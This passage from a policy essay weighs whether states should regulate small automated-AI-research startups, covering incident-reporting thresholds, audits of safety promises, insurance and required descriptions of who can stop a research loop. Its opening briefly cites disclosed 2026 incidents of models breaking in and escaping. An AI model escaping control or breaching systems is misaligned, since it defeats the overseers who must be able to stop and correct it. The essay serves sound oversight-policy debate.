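There is also little evidence that small developers are dangerous. The break-ins and escapes that companies disclosed in 2026 involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Magic's best model was well behind OpenAI's in mathematics, and Flint runs on a laptop. A legislature that regulated startups now would be acting on a forecast of what they might build.

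But evidence is lacking partly because of the rules. A startup whose models are all below 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to tell any of the three states about an incident, however serious. Startups can also rent the large laboratories' models and run them with fewer people watching. Some lawmakers already take the forecast seriously. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats the finding in California's law that smaller companies' models may become dangerous.

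Requiring companies to report incidents would help the government find out how dangerous small developers are, without having to decide in advance. It would cost a company very little in a year when nothing goes wrong. A state could apply the requirement to every company that spends more than $200 million a year on AI research, and add stronger duties if the reports showed a problem.

The last objection is that regulators may not know how to write good rules. In his early 2026 essay, Ball opposes government safety standards for automated research for now because he doubts that officials could design them well, and he thinks trying would probably make safety and security worse. Better AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written today could soon be out of date. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing frameworks largely agree on measures such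 as transparency and risk assessment but differ on what they should govern, which a rule for startups would have to settle.

Small research companies may be especially hard to oversee. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow the growth of large training runs by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the resulting models' capabilities. Thousands of small experiments in a rented data center give regulators much less information. Having to examine every company with a few research agents would also leave them less time for the largest laboratories.

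According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already evaluate abilities related to automated AI research. The groups behind the September letter to the Senate oppose leaving standards to the companies because they believe the companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust.

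Ball doesn't want to rely on trust alone either. He compares the present system to one in which Walmart had to publish its accounts but nobody audited them. He proposes that private organizations, under federal oversight, check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises and report what they find. Much of this work could be automated, which would help keep it affordable for new companies. For comparison, he estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, but that average includes very large companies and is a poor guide to what a startup would pay.

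Without any new law, an insurer could also require this kind of check before covering a laboratory. This requirement would put less pressure on a research startup that has no customers and may see little need for insurance.

Another gap in Ball's plan is that the three startups have published no safety frameworks for a verifier to check. They would first have to make safety commitments, either voluntarily or because a law required it. That law could leave the technical details to the companies and require each one to describe how its research loop works, who can stop it, and which changes the agents can make without a person's approval. A regulator would not need to know the best way to run automated research to notice that a company had failed to describe these things.
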